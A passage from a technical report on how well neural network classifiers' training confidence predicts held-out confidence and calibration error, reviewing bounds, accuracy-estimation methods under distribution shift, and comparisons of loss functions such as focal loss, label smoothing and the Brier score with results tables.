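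The level of training confidence is an even poorer guide to test confidence across datasets. A ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy had a test accuracy of 95.05% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.24% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 76.70% and its ECE was 17.17%. If both networks were overconfident in every bin, their mean test confidence was accuracy plus ECE, or about 99.3% and 93.9%. If both had also nearly fitted their training sets, their training confidence was close to 100% and couldn't have been used to predict the five-point difference in test confidence.

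### Predicting calibration error instead

Knowing held-out confidence wouldn't be enough anyway, because calibration also depends on accuracy. Carrell and colleagues tried to predict the calibration error itself. They start from the inequality given at the beginning of this report, by which test ECE is at most training ECE plus the difference between the two, and make a claim about each part:

- In most settings, networks trained with cross-entropy have a training ECE close to zero, even while their training error is still high.
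- In most settings, the difference between test ECE and training ECE is no larger than the difference between test error and training error.

If both claims hold, then approximately

test ECE ≤ |test error − training error|

The claim about training ECE is plausible because, as shown earlier, rescaling the logits to lower cross-entropy brings confidence close to training accuracy. It may not hold for other losses. For example, label smoothing encourages lower confidence, and a network that classifies every training example correctly with an average confidence of 0.90 has a training ECE of 0.10.

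Carrell and colleagues tested the claim about differences on six kinds of image network: ResNets, DenseNets, AlexNet, plain convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers (which apply fully connected layers to image patches). On the car and truck images from CIFAR-5m, the claim held throughout training for every architecture, and the two differences grew roughly in proportion. Experiments with all ten classes and 25,000 training images gave similar results.

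They also trained eight networks for 100 epochs each, on training sets of 500 to 10,000 images. Smaller training sets led to higher test error, and test ECE rose almost linearly with test error. By comparison, a network that saw new images in every epoch had a test ECE of about 5% or less over a wide range of test errors.

This experiment shows why training confidence is a poor guide to calibration on new data. All eight networks were flexible enough to fit their training sets, so each should have had training confidence close to 100% and training ECE close to zero. But their test ECE differed because they made different numbers of mistakes on new images.

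### Why test ECE approaches test error

For a network that is overconfident in every bin, test ECE can never exceed test error. Let w be a bin's share of the test examples. Confidence can't be more than 1, so

test ECE = Σ w × (confidence − accuracy) ≤ Σ w × (1 − accuracy) = test error

Once training error is zero and training ECE is close to zero, the claim about differences therefore adds little for an overconfident network and mainly rules out severe underconfidence. It is more informative earlier in training. For example, a network with 20% error on both training and test data should have a test ECE close to zero.

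In the limit of endless training described earlier, confidence goes to 1 and the two sums become equal, provided the logits on new data also keep growing.

Carrell and colleagues therefore give a useful rule, which is to expect poor calibration when a network does much better on its training data than on new data. But applying the rule means measuring the test error, which requires labelled held-out data, and anyone who has such data can also measure the ECE directly.

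Carrell and colleagues call their claims informal because they can't yet define "most settings" or "close to zero", and they say that neither claim holds universally. One exception is the run by Morosini and colleagues described earlier, in which training ECE rose midway through training before falling again. Carrell and colleagues also acknowledge that ECE can jump after tiny changes in the predictions. Training without data augmentation makes their gaps larger than in many practical applications.

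### A bound on the difference in ECE

Futami and Fujisawa proved a limit on the expected difference between training and test ECE for two-class problems:

expected |test ECE − training ECE| ≤ √(8 × (I + B ln 2) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples, B is the number of bins, and I measures how much the difference between training ECE and test ECE depends on which examples the network trained on. To define I, take n pairs of examples and flip a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set and which into the test set. I is the amount of information the difference in ECE after training gives about the coin flips, assuming we know all the pairs.

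Even when I is zero, the bound is loose. With 15 bins and 4,000 training examples it is

√(8 × 15 × 0.693 / 4,000) = 0.144

or 14.4 percentage points. Bringing it down to 1 point would take about 830,000 examples. In experiments with two-class versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, the bound fell as the training set grew. With few examples and many bins it sometimes exceeded 1, which is no limit at all because ECE can't be larger than 1.

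Estimating I also requires both training and test data, so the bound can't replace a held-out set, though it can help explain when calibration carries over from training to test data.

Futami and Fujisawa also tested whether training data can correct confidence. They grouped examples by the predicted probability of the positive class, then replaced that probability with the share of positive labels in the group. They computed these shares from either the whole training set or 100 separate examples. They trained the networks with either a standard optimizer or SGLD, which adds random noise to each update. The table shows the difference in ECE remaining after the correction.

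| Data and optimizer | Correction from 100 separate examples | Correction from the training set |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Adam | 0.85% | 0.58% |
| MNIST, SGLD | 1.01% | 0.72% |
| CIFAR-10, SGD | 1.39% | 1.97% |
| CIFAR-10, SGLD | 1.09% | 0.89% |

Reusing the training data worked better in three of the four cases, although 100 examples are a weak baseline. It did worse for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD, the case most like the networks in this report. Memorisation would explain this. If a network assigns probabilities near 0 or 1 and is right about every training example, the share of positive labels in each group is exactly 0 or 1. The correction then leaves an overconfident network unchanged or makes it slightly more confident.

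### Training methods that prevent memorisation

Training confidence predicts held-out confidence if no single training example can influence the network much. *What You See is What You Get* makes this precise. Suppose that replacing one training example changes the probability of any outcome of training by at most δ. Then, for any quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the network and an example, the expected values on training data and new data differ by at most δ.

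Confidence is such a quantity, and so is correctness, which is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The limit therefore applies to both the confidence gap and the accuracy gap.

Differentially private training, which limits each example's influence and adds noise to protect the people in the data, provides such a guarantee. Its strength depends on a parameter ε, and smaller values mean more privacy. In the simplest case,

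δ = (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

With ε = 0.1, the expected confidence gap is at most 5 percentage points. With ε = 1, the limit is 46 points, which is too loose to be useful. The stricter guarantee also keeps training accuracy from being far above held-out accuracy on average, the situation that makes training confidence misleading. If a method with ε = 0.1 produces networks that average 80% accuracy on held-out data, their average training accuracy can't be above 85%.

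These limits apply to averages over many possible training sets and runs, so a single run could still mislead. The paper gives an extreme, artificial example in which classifiers misclassify half of new examples in every run. On the training data, they get everything right in half of the runs and everything wrong in the other half. Average accuracy is therefore 50% on both training and new data, but the training accuracy from a single run is uninformative about new examples. For private training, the paper also proves a limit on the typical difference within a run, which is four times as large as the limit on averages. With ε = 0.1, the within-run limit is about 20 points and requires a training set of at least 800 examples.

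Ordinary training has no such guarantee, and networks that memorise their data clearly violate it.

### Estimating accuracy from a drop in confidence

Running the network on new inputs gives its confidence on them, but measuring its accuracy also requires labels. When there are no labels, several methods estimate accuracy by comparing the network's confidence on the new data with its confidence on a labelled baseline.

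Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed the difference of confidences. If mean confidence is 5 points lower on the new data than on the baseline, the simplest version of the method assumes that accuracy is 5 points lower too. With A for accuracy and C for mean confidence,

estimated A(new) = A(baseline) − [C(baseline) − C(new)]

Rearranging the terms gives

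estimated A(new) = C(new) − [C(baseline) − A(baseline)]

The last bracket is the network's overconfidence on the baseline dataset. The method subtracts this from the network's confidence on the new dataset, so its estimate is exact if the network is equally overconfident on both.

Guillory and colleagues tested ways to predict the accuracy of twelve kinds of ImageNet network on new image collections, including sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. Assuming that accuracy stayed the same gave an average error of 23 percentage points. Using mean confidence as the estimate reduced the error to 9.2 points, and subtracting the baseline overconfidence reduced it to 7.2. Their best method, which also fitted a regression to labelled, artificially corrupted images, had an error of 5.0 points.

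In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues use a threshold instead of an average. They set the threshold so that the share of baseline examples with confidence above it equals the baseline accuracy. If accuracy is 95%, for example, 95% of the baseline examples have confidence above the threshold. The estimated accuracy on new data is the share of new examples above that threshold.

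Two recent comparisons tested both methods more widely. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 18 combinations of dataset and type of change, with several architectures and networks saved at different points in training. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) used 197 changed versions of CIFAR images and photographs of skin lesions, with training sets that had many more examples of some classes than of others.

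The table gives average errors in percentage points. The rows use different data, so the methods should be compared only within a row.

| Study and data | Mean confidence | Difference of confidences | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guillory and colleagues, ImageNet, natural changes | 9.2 | 7.2 | – |
| Garg and colleagues, ImageNet, natural changes* | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Garg and colleagues, Living-17, new subgroups* | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 |
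| Li, Zhao and colleagues, 18 combinations | 12.3 | 12.7 | 8.5 |
| Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 197 changes | 7.3* | 10.4 | 4.4 |

\* After temperature scaling on held-out data.

The threshold method did best in every row where it was tested, but no method is reliable everywhere. Even the threshold method was off by 14.5 points on Living-17, a dataset with 17 broad classes of living things, where the new data contained kinds absent from training. In the comparison by Li, Zhao and colleagues, the difference of confidences did slightly worse overall than plain mean confidence, but on handwritten digits its error was only 2.0 points, against 10.3 for the threshold method.

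Both recent papers also propose improvements. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues fit a separate correction for each predicted class, because networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. This reduced the threshold method's error from 4.4 to 3.5 points. Li, Zhao and colleagues combine the network's predictions with those of CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of images and captions. This method had the lowest average error in their comparison, 6.5 points, although it came first in only 6 of the 18 combinations.

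Garg and colleagues proved that no method can correctly estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs under every possible change in the data. Two datasets can have the same inputs but different correct labels. A method that sees only the inputs must give the same estimate for both, even though the network's accuracy differs.

### Why the baseline must be held-out data

All of these studies take their baseline from labelled data that the network did not train on. To see why, suppose the network in the previous section's worked example has a mean confidence of 93.25% on a new, unlabelled dataset.

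| Baseline | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Drop in confidence | Estimated accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | 95% | 98.25% | 5 points | 90% |
| Training data | 100% | 99.8% | 6.55 points | 93.45% |

The network isn't overconfident on its training data, so with the training baseline there is nothing to subtract and the estimate is almost the same as the new confidence. The same baseline would give an estimated accuracy of 98.45% on the held-out data, but the true accuracy is 95%.

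When a network classifies its training set almost perfectly, using that set as the baseline means assuming that the network isn't overconfident on new data, which is what we want to find out.

The threshold method fails in a similar way. When training accuracy is 100%, no training example can fall below the threshold, so the threshold can't be higher than the lowest training confidence. If the threshold is set at that lowest value, say 0.60, and 99% of new predictions have higher confidence, the method estimates 99% accuracy, however many of those predictions are wrong.

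Temperature scaling on held-out data can make confidence a much better estimate of accuracy. When Garg and colleagues used mean confidence to estimate accuracy on natural distribution shifts of ImageNet, the average error was 18.1 points. Fitting a single temperature on held-out data from the original distribution reduced the error to 6.0 points.

Guillory and colleagues point out that methods using only the network and its training data give the same accuracy estimate for every new dataset. Training confidence has the same limitation because it is fixed once training ends, while accuracy may be 95% on one hospital's images and 80% on another's.

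## How do loss functions change the two confidences?

Cross-entropy keeps raising the confidence of a training example no matter how well the network already classifies it. Other losses raise it more slowly, or stop at a confidence below 1. All of these losses act only on the training data, so we can use their formulas to work out where training confidence is heading, but we need experiments to find out how they affect held-out confidence.

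### Losses that approach full confidence more slowly

The Brier score sums the squared differences between the predicted probability of each class and its label (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others). Focal loss is cross-entropy times (1 − p)^γ, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. Like cross-entropy, both reach their minimum at p = 1.

To compare their speeds, take one training example with two classes and let training change only its margin m. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the margin grows as fast as the loss slopes downward:

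dm/dt = −d(loss)/dm

As before, 1 − p is almost e^(−m) when m is large.

For cross-entropy, the slope found earlier gives dm/dt = 1 − p ≈ e^(−m). Multiplying both sides by e^m shows that e^m grows by about 1 per unit of time, so after a long time t, e^m ≈ t and 1 − p ≈ 1/t.

For the Brier score, both classes contribute (1 − p)². Keeping one of the two terms only rescales time, and gives dm/dt = 2p(1 − p)² ≈ 2e^(−2m). Therefore e^(2m) grows by 4 per unit of time, so 1 − p ≈ 1/(2√t).

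For focal loss, −ln p is almost 1 − p when p is close to 1, so the loss is almost (1 − p)^(γ+1). This gives dm/dt ≈ (γ + 1)e^(−(γ+1)m), and e^((γ+1)m) grows by (γ + 1)² per unit of time. Therefore

1 − p ≈ [(γ + 1)² t]^(−1/(γ+1))

| Loss | 1 − p after a long time t | 1 − p at t = 10,000 | Time to reach a confidence of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1/t | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Brier score | 1/(2√t) | 0.005 | 2,500 |
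| Focal loss, γ = 1 | 1/(2√t) | 0.005 | 2,500 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | (9t)^(−1/3) | 0.022 | about 110,000 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | (16t)^(−1/4) | 0.05 | about 6 million |

Training ten times as long divides the remaining distance to full confidence by 10 under cross-entropy, by 3.2 under the Brier score and by 1.8 under focal loss with γ = 3. A network trained with focal loss may therefore finish well short of full confidence, even though the loss does not prevent the network from reaching it.

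These times can't be converted into epochs, because a real network moves the margins of thousands of examples at once through shared weights. Adam would also undo some of the slowdown, because it takes larger steps after a period of small gradients.

Focal loss doesn't hold back from the start. Mukhoti and colleagues show that its slope equals the slope of cross-entropy times a factor

g = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p

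With γ = 3, this factor is 1.29 at a true-class confidence of 0.1, 0.38 at 0.5 and 0.004 at 0.9. Badly fitted examples therefore get a larger gradient than under cross-entropy, and well-fitted ones get almost none. If γ is 7 or more, the factor is close to zero even at a confidence of 0.5, so training can stall while predictions are still ambiguous.

The Brier score has a small slope when the true-class confidence is near either 0 or 1. At a true-class confidence of 0.01, the slope with respect to the margin is 0.99 under cross-entropy, but 0.02 under the one-term Brier score used above. Training with the Brier score therefore hardly changes the confidence on training examples that the classifier gets confidently wrong.

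Mukhoti and colleagues also interpret focal loss as rewarding spread-out predictions, because it is never smaller than a measure of misfit minus γ times the entropy of the output. This lower bound helps explain why focal loss reduces confidence, but it doesn't predict the final confidence. With two classes and γ = 3, the bound is lowest at a confidence of about 0.63, while focal loss itself is lowest at 1.

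### Losses with a finite target

Label smoothing replaces the label of 1 with something lower. In the standard version, which Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023), in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, give, a smoothing factor α and K classes lead to a target of 1 − α + α/K for the correct class and α/K for each of the others. With α = 0.05 and ten classes, the targets are 0.955 and 0.005. (Mukhoti and colleagues divide α among the wrong classes only, so their target is 0.95.)

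If the nine wrong classes are tied, the margin now moves at the rate 0.955 − p, so training lowers confidence once it passes 0.955. The margin settles at ln(0.955/0.005) = 5.25. Close to that point, the remaining distance halves about every 16 units of time, so the margin doesn't go through a long, slow climb.

Label smoothing also changes how to read a training log. The smoothed loss is 0.282 even when every probability exactly matches its target. Applying exp(−loss) to it gives 0.754, which badly underestimates the true-class confidence.

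The shortcut for estimating overconfidence on a fitted training set, which subtracts the confidence gap from the accuracy gap, also needs a correction because training confidence is no longer close to training accuracy. Suppose training accuracy is 100%, training confidence 95.5%, held-out accuracy 95% and held-out confidence 92%. The accuracy gap is 5 points and the confidence gap is 3.5, so the shortcut gives 1.5 points of overconfidence. Adding training confidence minus training accuracy, which is −4.5 points, gives the correct result of −3, meaning the network is underconfident by 3 points.

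Squared error on the raw outputs also has a finite target. It compares the logits with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, whereas the Brier score compares probabilities after softmax. If a ten-class network fits these targets perfectly, applying softmax to its outputs gives a confidence of e/(e + 9) = 0.23. Accuracy is 100%, so training ECE is 0.77. Morosini and colleagues saw this kind of failure in their small networks. With squared error, training ECE rose and then stayed high instead of falling back to zero, which they attribute to systematic underconfidence. The main problem is the scale of the logits, and a temperature of about 0.19 would raise the confidence from 0.23 to 0.95.

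Maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) is a penalty added to cross-entropy. It is a smooth substitute for calibration error that an optimizer can reduce directly. But once a classifier fits its training set perfectly, calibration error on that set is 1 minus confidence, so reducing it means raising confidence. There is therefore little reason to expect the penalty to prevent overconfidence on new data.

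### What happens when examples can't be told apart

The limits above assume that the network can fit each example separately. It can't do this for the indistinguishable blurry photographs from the beginning, 70% of which are cats. For these, cross-entropy and the Brier score are both lowest when the network assigns "cat" a probability of 0.70. The minimum moves to 0.67 with label smoothing (α = 0.05, ten classes) and to 0.56 with focal loss (γ = 3).

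Statisticians call a loss a strictly proper scoring rule if its average is lowest only at the true probabilities. Horowitz and Gal (2026) point out in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* that neither focal loss nor label smoothing has this property. As a result, focal loss delays the approach to full confidence on examples the network can fit one by one, which helps if held-out accuracy is lower. On examples the network can't fit, focal loss makes it underconfident even on the training data.

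### Raising γ on CIFAR

Mukhoti and colleagues trained four ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, one with cross-entropy and three with focal loss, using γ = 1, 2 and 3. The last layer's weights were larger under focal loss at first, but ended up larger under cross-entropy. This fits the factor g by which focal loss scales the cross-entropy gradient, since g is above 1 for poorly fitted examples and below 1 for well-fitted ones.

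Focal loss largely prevented the late rise in test loss described earlier, because the loss on misclassified test images rose much less. On correctly classified test images, cross-entropy had the lower loss throughout, because it gave higher confidence. Focal loss therefore lowers confidence on both right and wrong answers, which reduces test loss overall because a confident mistake adds much more loss than a hesitant correct answer.

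Vasilev and D'yakonov evaluated networks that Mukhoti and colleagues had trained and released. The table shows test ECE in percent for four of them.

| Network and data | Cross-entropy | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | Label smoothing, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.26 | 3.88 | 2.55 | 1.58 | 3.07 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.25 | 2.66 | 1.57 | 1.98 | 4.33 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 18.14 | 13.36 | 8.60 | 4.99 | 8.15 |
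| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 20.90 | 14.54 | 8.40 | 4.49 | 13.27 |

ECE usually falls as γ rises, but for the Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, the most accurate of these networks, ECE is slightly higher at γ = 3 than at γ = 2. On CIFAR-100, where accuracy is lower, ECE is still 4 to 5% even at γ = 3. How much the loss should limit confidence depends on how accurate the network is on new data, and neither γ nor the smoothing factor adjusts to that accuracy.

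### Five losses before and after temperature scaling

Ghosh and colleagues compared more losses on more datasets. For focal loss, they used Mukhoti and colleagues' FLSD-53, which sets γ to 5 for training examples with a true-class confidence below 0.2 and to 3 for all others. Each cell of the table shows the test ECE, in percent, before and after temperature scaling. BERT is a language model pretrained on a large amount of text.

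| Network and data | Cross-entropy | Brier score | MMCE | Label smoothing | FLSD-53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.24 → 2.11 | 1.78 → 1.24 | 4.52 → 2.12 | 3.86 → 2.97 | 1.63 → 1.42 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.17 → 3.71 | 6.57 → 3.66 | 15.28 → 2.32 | 7.86 → 4.10 | 5.64 → 2.97 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 7.81 → 3.73 | 3.42 → 2.98 | 8.49 → 4.25 | 9.12 → 4.66 | 2.86 → 2.48 |
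| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.93 → 1.50 | 3.91 → 3.59 | 9.30 → 4.22 | 10.05 → 4.53 | 16.77 → 2.62 |
| Convolutional network, 20 Newsgroups | 18.57 → 4.08 | 13.52 → 3.13 | 15.23 → 6.45 | 4.36 → 2.62 | 8.86 → 2.13 |
| BERT, 20 Newsgroups | 8.47 → 4.46 | 5.91 → 4.40 | 8.30 → 4.60 | 6.01 → 5.69 | 8.63 → 3.91 |

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, training with the Brier score or FLSD-53 gives less than half the ECE of cross-entropy before temperature scaling. On the two CIFAR datasets, MMCE has about the same ECE as cross-entropy and needs similarly high temperatures (on CIFAR-10, 2.65 for MMCE and 2.52 for cross-entropy). This would be expected if the MMCE penalty stops restraining confidence once the model has fitted the training set.

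The order reverses on ImageNet, where FLSD-53 has an ECE of 16.77%, against 2.93% for cross-entropy, because it makes the network underconfident at most confidence levels. Its accuracy was 71.5%, so if it was underconfident in every bin, its mean test confidence was only about 55%. Cross-entropy was already slightly underconfident there, with a best temperature of 0.88, so the network's confidence didn't need to be lowered. Focal loss may do so much damage here because, as with the blurry photographs, a network that can't fit all its training examples settles below their true probabilities. BERT has a milder form of the same problem, with a best temperature of 0.80 under FLSD-53.

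Temperature scaling removes most of these differences. On CIFAR-100, the advantage of FLSD-53 over cross-entropy shrinks from 11.5 points to 0.7, and on ImageNet its disadvantage shrinks from 13.8 points to 1.1. These losses mostly change the overall scale of the logits, which a single temperature can correct after training.

Ghosh and colleagues tested 15 combinations of network and dataset. The number of combinations in which each loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy shows what difference remains after that correction.

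| Loss | Better than cross-entropy as trained | Better after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| MMCE | 9 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Label smoothing | 7 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| FLSD-53 | 11 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

These counts give tiny differences the same weight as large ones. They also don't replicate the earlier work, because the two papers probably evaluated the same trained networks. The test errors match those of Mukhoti and colleagues to the second decimal place for every CIFAR network and for the convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups.

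Test error also differs between losses. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ResNet-50's test error was 42.9% with cross-entropy, 45.1% with FLSD-53 and 46.3% with the Brier score. Someone who cares mostly about accuracy might reasonably choose cross-entropy there and correct the model's confidence later.

### Newer comparisons

Xie and colleagues repeated part of this comparison in 2026 and added a fine-tuned language model. Each cell gives ECE in percent, with accuracy in brackets.

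| Network and data | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 3.36 (94.57) | 3.74 (94.78) | 1.81 (94.40) |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 9.19 (76.75) | 3.96 (76.77) | 1.77 (75.88) |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 5.54 (64.45) | 3.78 (63.58) | 1.57 (62.94) |
| Llama3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 17.24 (81.31) | 15.23 (79.81) | 12.97 (80.94) |
| Llama3-8B, ARC-Easy | 6.54 (92.81) | 3.83 (91.91) | 4.34 (91.93) |
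| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 6.42 (93.40) | 3.16 (92.83) | 4.49 (93.63) |

Focal loss gave better calibration than cross-entropy in every row, though usually with slightly lower accuracy. Label smoothing made calibration worse on CIFAR-10, where held-out accuracy is high and there is little overconfidence to remove.

The rest of the training procedure can matter as much as the loss. Xie and colleagues reported an ECE of 9.19% for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy, while Ghosh and colleagues reported 17.17% for the same architecture, dataset and loss, at almost identical accuracy.

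On the language model, part of label smoothing's advantage depends on how ECE is computed. With equal-mass bins, its ECE on SciQ rises from 3.16% to 5.61% and cross-entropy's falls slightly to 6.10%, so the advantage shrinks from 3.3 points to 0.5. Label smoothing may put most predictions in a narrow range of confidence, where overconfident and underconfident answers cancel within a single wide bin.

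Kallel and colleagues trained a network to predict class probabilities in several steps, using reinforcement learning to reward each step for any increase in the log probability of the label. In the limit where the predictions stop being random, the ideal predictions are the same as for cross-entropy. But training limits how far the predictions can move in each round, so confidence rises more slowly than accuracy.

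The tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10N, in which people relabelled the training images and made some mistakes. One set of CIFAR-10N labels, aggregated from several people, is wrong for 9% of the images, and the worst set is wrong for 40%. With ordinary cross-entropy training, final ECE rose with label noise. With the step-by-step method, confidence levelled off lower when labels were noisier, and final ECE was lower than with cross-entropy for all three sets of labels.

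The comparison looks different when each method uses the network with its best validation loss.

| Training labels | Cross-entropy: accuracy | Cross-entropy: ECE | Step-by-step: accuracy | Step-by-step: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.6% | 4.9% | 92.6% | 3.0% |
| 9% wrong | 85.7% | 1.1% | 88.0% | 8.1% |
| 40% wrong | 75.4% | 17.6% | 73.6% | 28.4% |

Cross-entropy is now the better calibrated of the two on both noisy versions, because the chosen epoch falls in the short period before it becomes overconfident. The high figures in the last row may reflect underconfidence, because a network that has learned how often the noisy labels are right will underestimate its accuracy on clean test labels. The step-by-step method also took about ten times as long to train, which on this evidence is often unnecessary because choosing the right epoch solves the same problem.

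### Does restraining confidence destroy information?

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that losses which restrain confidence make later correction less effective. In their view, these losses bring average confidence into line with accuracy but make easy and hard examples harder to tell apart.

For example, suppose half of the held-out examples are easy and half are hard. Network A is overconfident because all its margins are exactly twice as large as they should be. Network B's mean confidence equals its accuracy, 84.5%, but it gives easy and hard examples similar confidence.

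| Held-out examples | Accuracy of both networks | Confidence of A | Confidence of A with T = 2 | Confidence of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 99% | 99.99% | 99% | 92% |
| Hard half | 70% | 84.5% | 70% | 77% |
| ECE | – | 7.7% | 0% | 7.0% |

As trained, B has the lower ECE. A temperature of 2 corrects A completely, but no temperature brings B's ECE below about 6.9%. Raising B's confidence improves calibration on the easy half and worsens it on the hard half, and lowering it does the reverse.

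Wang and colleagues trained a 32-layer ResNet on three image datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and a small convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups. The table gives test ECE in percent, averaged over five runs, before and after temperature scaling. It also gives accuracy for cross-entropy and focal loss.

| Data | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, focal loss |
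|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 | 1.01 → 0.80 | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 3.00 → 1.39 | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 2.34 → 2.14 | 64.6% | 60.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 | 3.82 → 3.77 | 72.9% | 59.2% |

Cross-entropy starts out worst on every dataset but ends up best of these three losses. Wang and colleagues recorded when the network learned each training image, defined as the epoch after which it always classified that image correctly, to look for the lost information. Under cross-entropy, the largest logits covered a wide range and partly separated images learned early from those learned late. Under label smoothing, the largest logits had a narrow range, with little separation between the two groups.

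At every epoch, they also computed the lowest ECE that any temperature could achieve on the test data. With label smoothing, this minimum began to rise partway through training, and it rose earlier and further when the smoothing was stronger. This is better evidence for their argument than the final ECE figures, because the rise can't be due to the choice of temperature.

The results for focal loss are less convincing. Wang and colleagues chose γ and the other coefficients by test ECE before temperature scaling, although the question was which loss does best afterwards. That procedure selected coefficients that strongly restrain confidence, which lowered focal loss's accuracy on 20 Newsgroups by almost 14 points. When they compared several values of γ, focal loss with γ = 1 had the lowest ECE after scaling on 20 Newsgroups.

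On the two CIFAR datasets, inverse focal loss gave the best result after scaling, even though it encourages overconfidence. It multiplies cross-entropy by (1 + p)^γ. Close to full confidence, it pushes the margin about 2^γ times as hard as cross-entropy does, so 1 − p still falls as 1/t, but with a smaller constant. Plain cross-entropy did very well on SVHN, and no loss was best everywhere.

Ghosh and colleagues tested 15 combinations. After temperature scaling, label smoothing beat cross-entropy in only two of them, which supports the objection. The Brier score and FLSD-53 still beat cross-entropy in most of the combinations where they had done so before scaling, which doesn't support it.

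Mukhoti and colleagues found a similar split when they tested whether networks trained on CIFAR-10 are less certain about unfamiliar images. They measured this with AUROC, here the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher-entropy prediction than a familiar one. For a ResNet-110, with noisy versions of the CIFAR-10 images as the unfamiliar ones, AUROC was 77.5% with cross-entropy, 82.3% with focal loss and 72.2% with label smoothing. Focal loss gave a higher AUROC than cross-entropy in all four of their comparisons, and label smoothing gave a lower one than cross-entropy in three. Temperature scaling changed these figures only slightly.

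Recognizing unfamiliar images is a different task from recognizing misclassified ones, though. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that most calibration methods are useless or harmful when low confidence is used to filter out wrong predictions. This supports the objection, because catching errors this way requires hard examples to have lower confidence than easy ones.

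Horowitz and Gal's more recent method adds a penalty to cross-entropy when the network gives very different predictions to training examples that it represents similarly. They show that averaging the confidences of two such examples can remove errors that differ between them, but not overconfidence that they share. Temperature scaling can reduce shared overconfidence, so the two methods should complement each other.

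They compared their method with cross-entropy and six other training methods on image, text and tabular data, applying the same corrections to all. After temperature scaling, their method had the lowest test cross-entropy in seven of eight image and tabular settings. Before scaling, ECE was its weakest metric, so ranking the methods by uncorrected ECE would have underrated it. The result suggests that training can improve confidence in ways that remain after temperature scaling, provided it changes more than the overall scale.

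### Comparing losses fairly

A comparison of losses should use networks of equal accuracy, or at least report accuracy beside every calibration figure. For an overconfident network, ECE can't exceed the error rate, so a less accurate network has more room for calibration error. Strongly restraining confidence can also lower ECE while making predictions less useful. Horowitz and Gal therefore count one method as better than another only if it is at least as good on both accuracy and ECE, and strictly better on one. They also choose coefficients and epochs for every method by validation cross-entropy, which penalises a loss of accuracy as well as poor calibration. Since the results of Kallel and colleagues changed with the choice of epoch, all methods in a comparison should use the same rule to choose it.

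The results should also include mean confidence and accuracy on both training and held-out data. None of the tables above includes training confidence, so we can't tell whether a loss improved held-out calibration by lowering confidence everywhere or mainly on new examples. We should also compute cross-entropy without smoothing or weighting for every network, because the values of different training losses aren't comparable.

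A comparison of losses should report ECE before and after temperature scaling, along with the chosen temperature. ECE before scaling matters to anyone who will use the network as it is, and ECE after scaling shows how much of the difference between losses remains after a simple correction. The temperature shows the direction of the error. The value of 2.16 for cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 indicates overconfidence, and 0.74 for FLSD-53 on ImageNet indicates underconfidence.

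The temperature must be fitted on held-out data. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out that the best temperature is effectively zero if a network classifies every calibration example correctly. Fitting the temperature on a perfectly classified training set would therefore push every network to full confidence, including one trained with a loss meant to prevent it.

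## Can training confidence be used to steer validation confidence?

Ghosh and colleagues used the loose link they had found between training and validation confidence to design a training method, AdaFocal. At regular intervals, the method compares confidence with accuracy on validation data, then adjusts γ, the exponent in focal loss, for training examples of similar confidence. A higher γ usually keeps confidence lower.

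A single γ can't calibrate a network well at every confidence level. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and sorted the validation images by confidence into 15 equal-mass bins, γ = 4 gave the lowest ECE overall. In the lowest bin, γ = 3 still left the network overconfident, while in the middle bin γ = 3 worked well and γ = 4 made the network underconfident.

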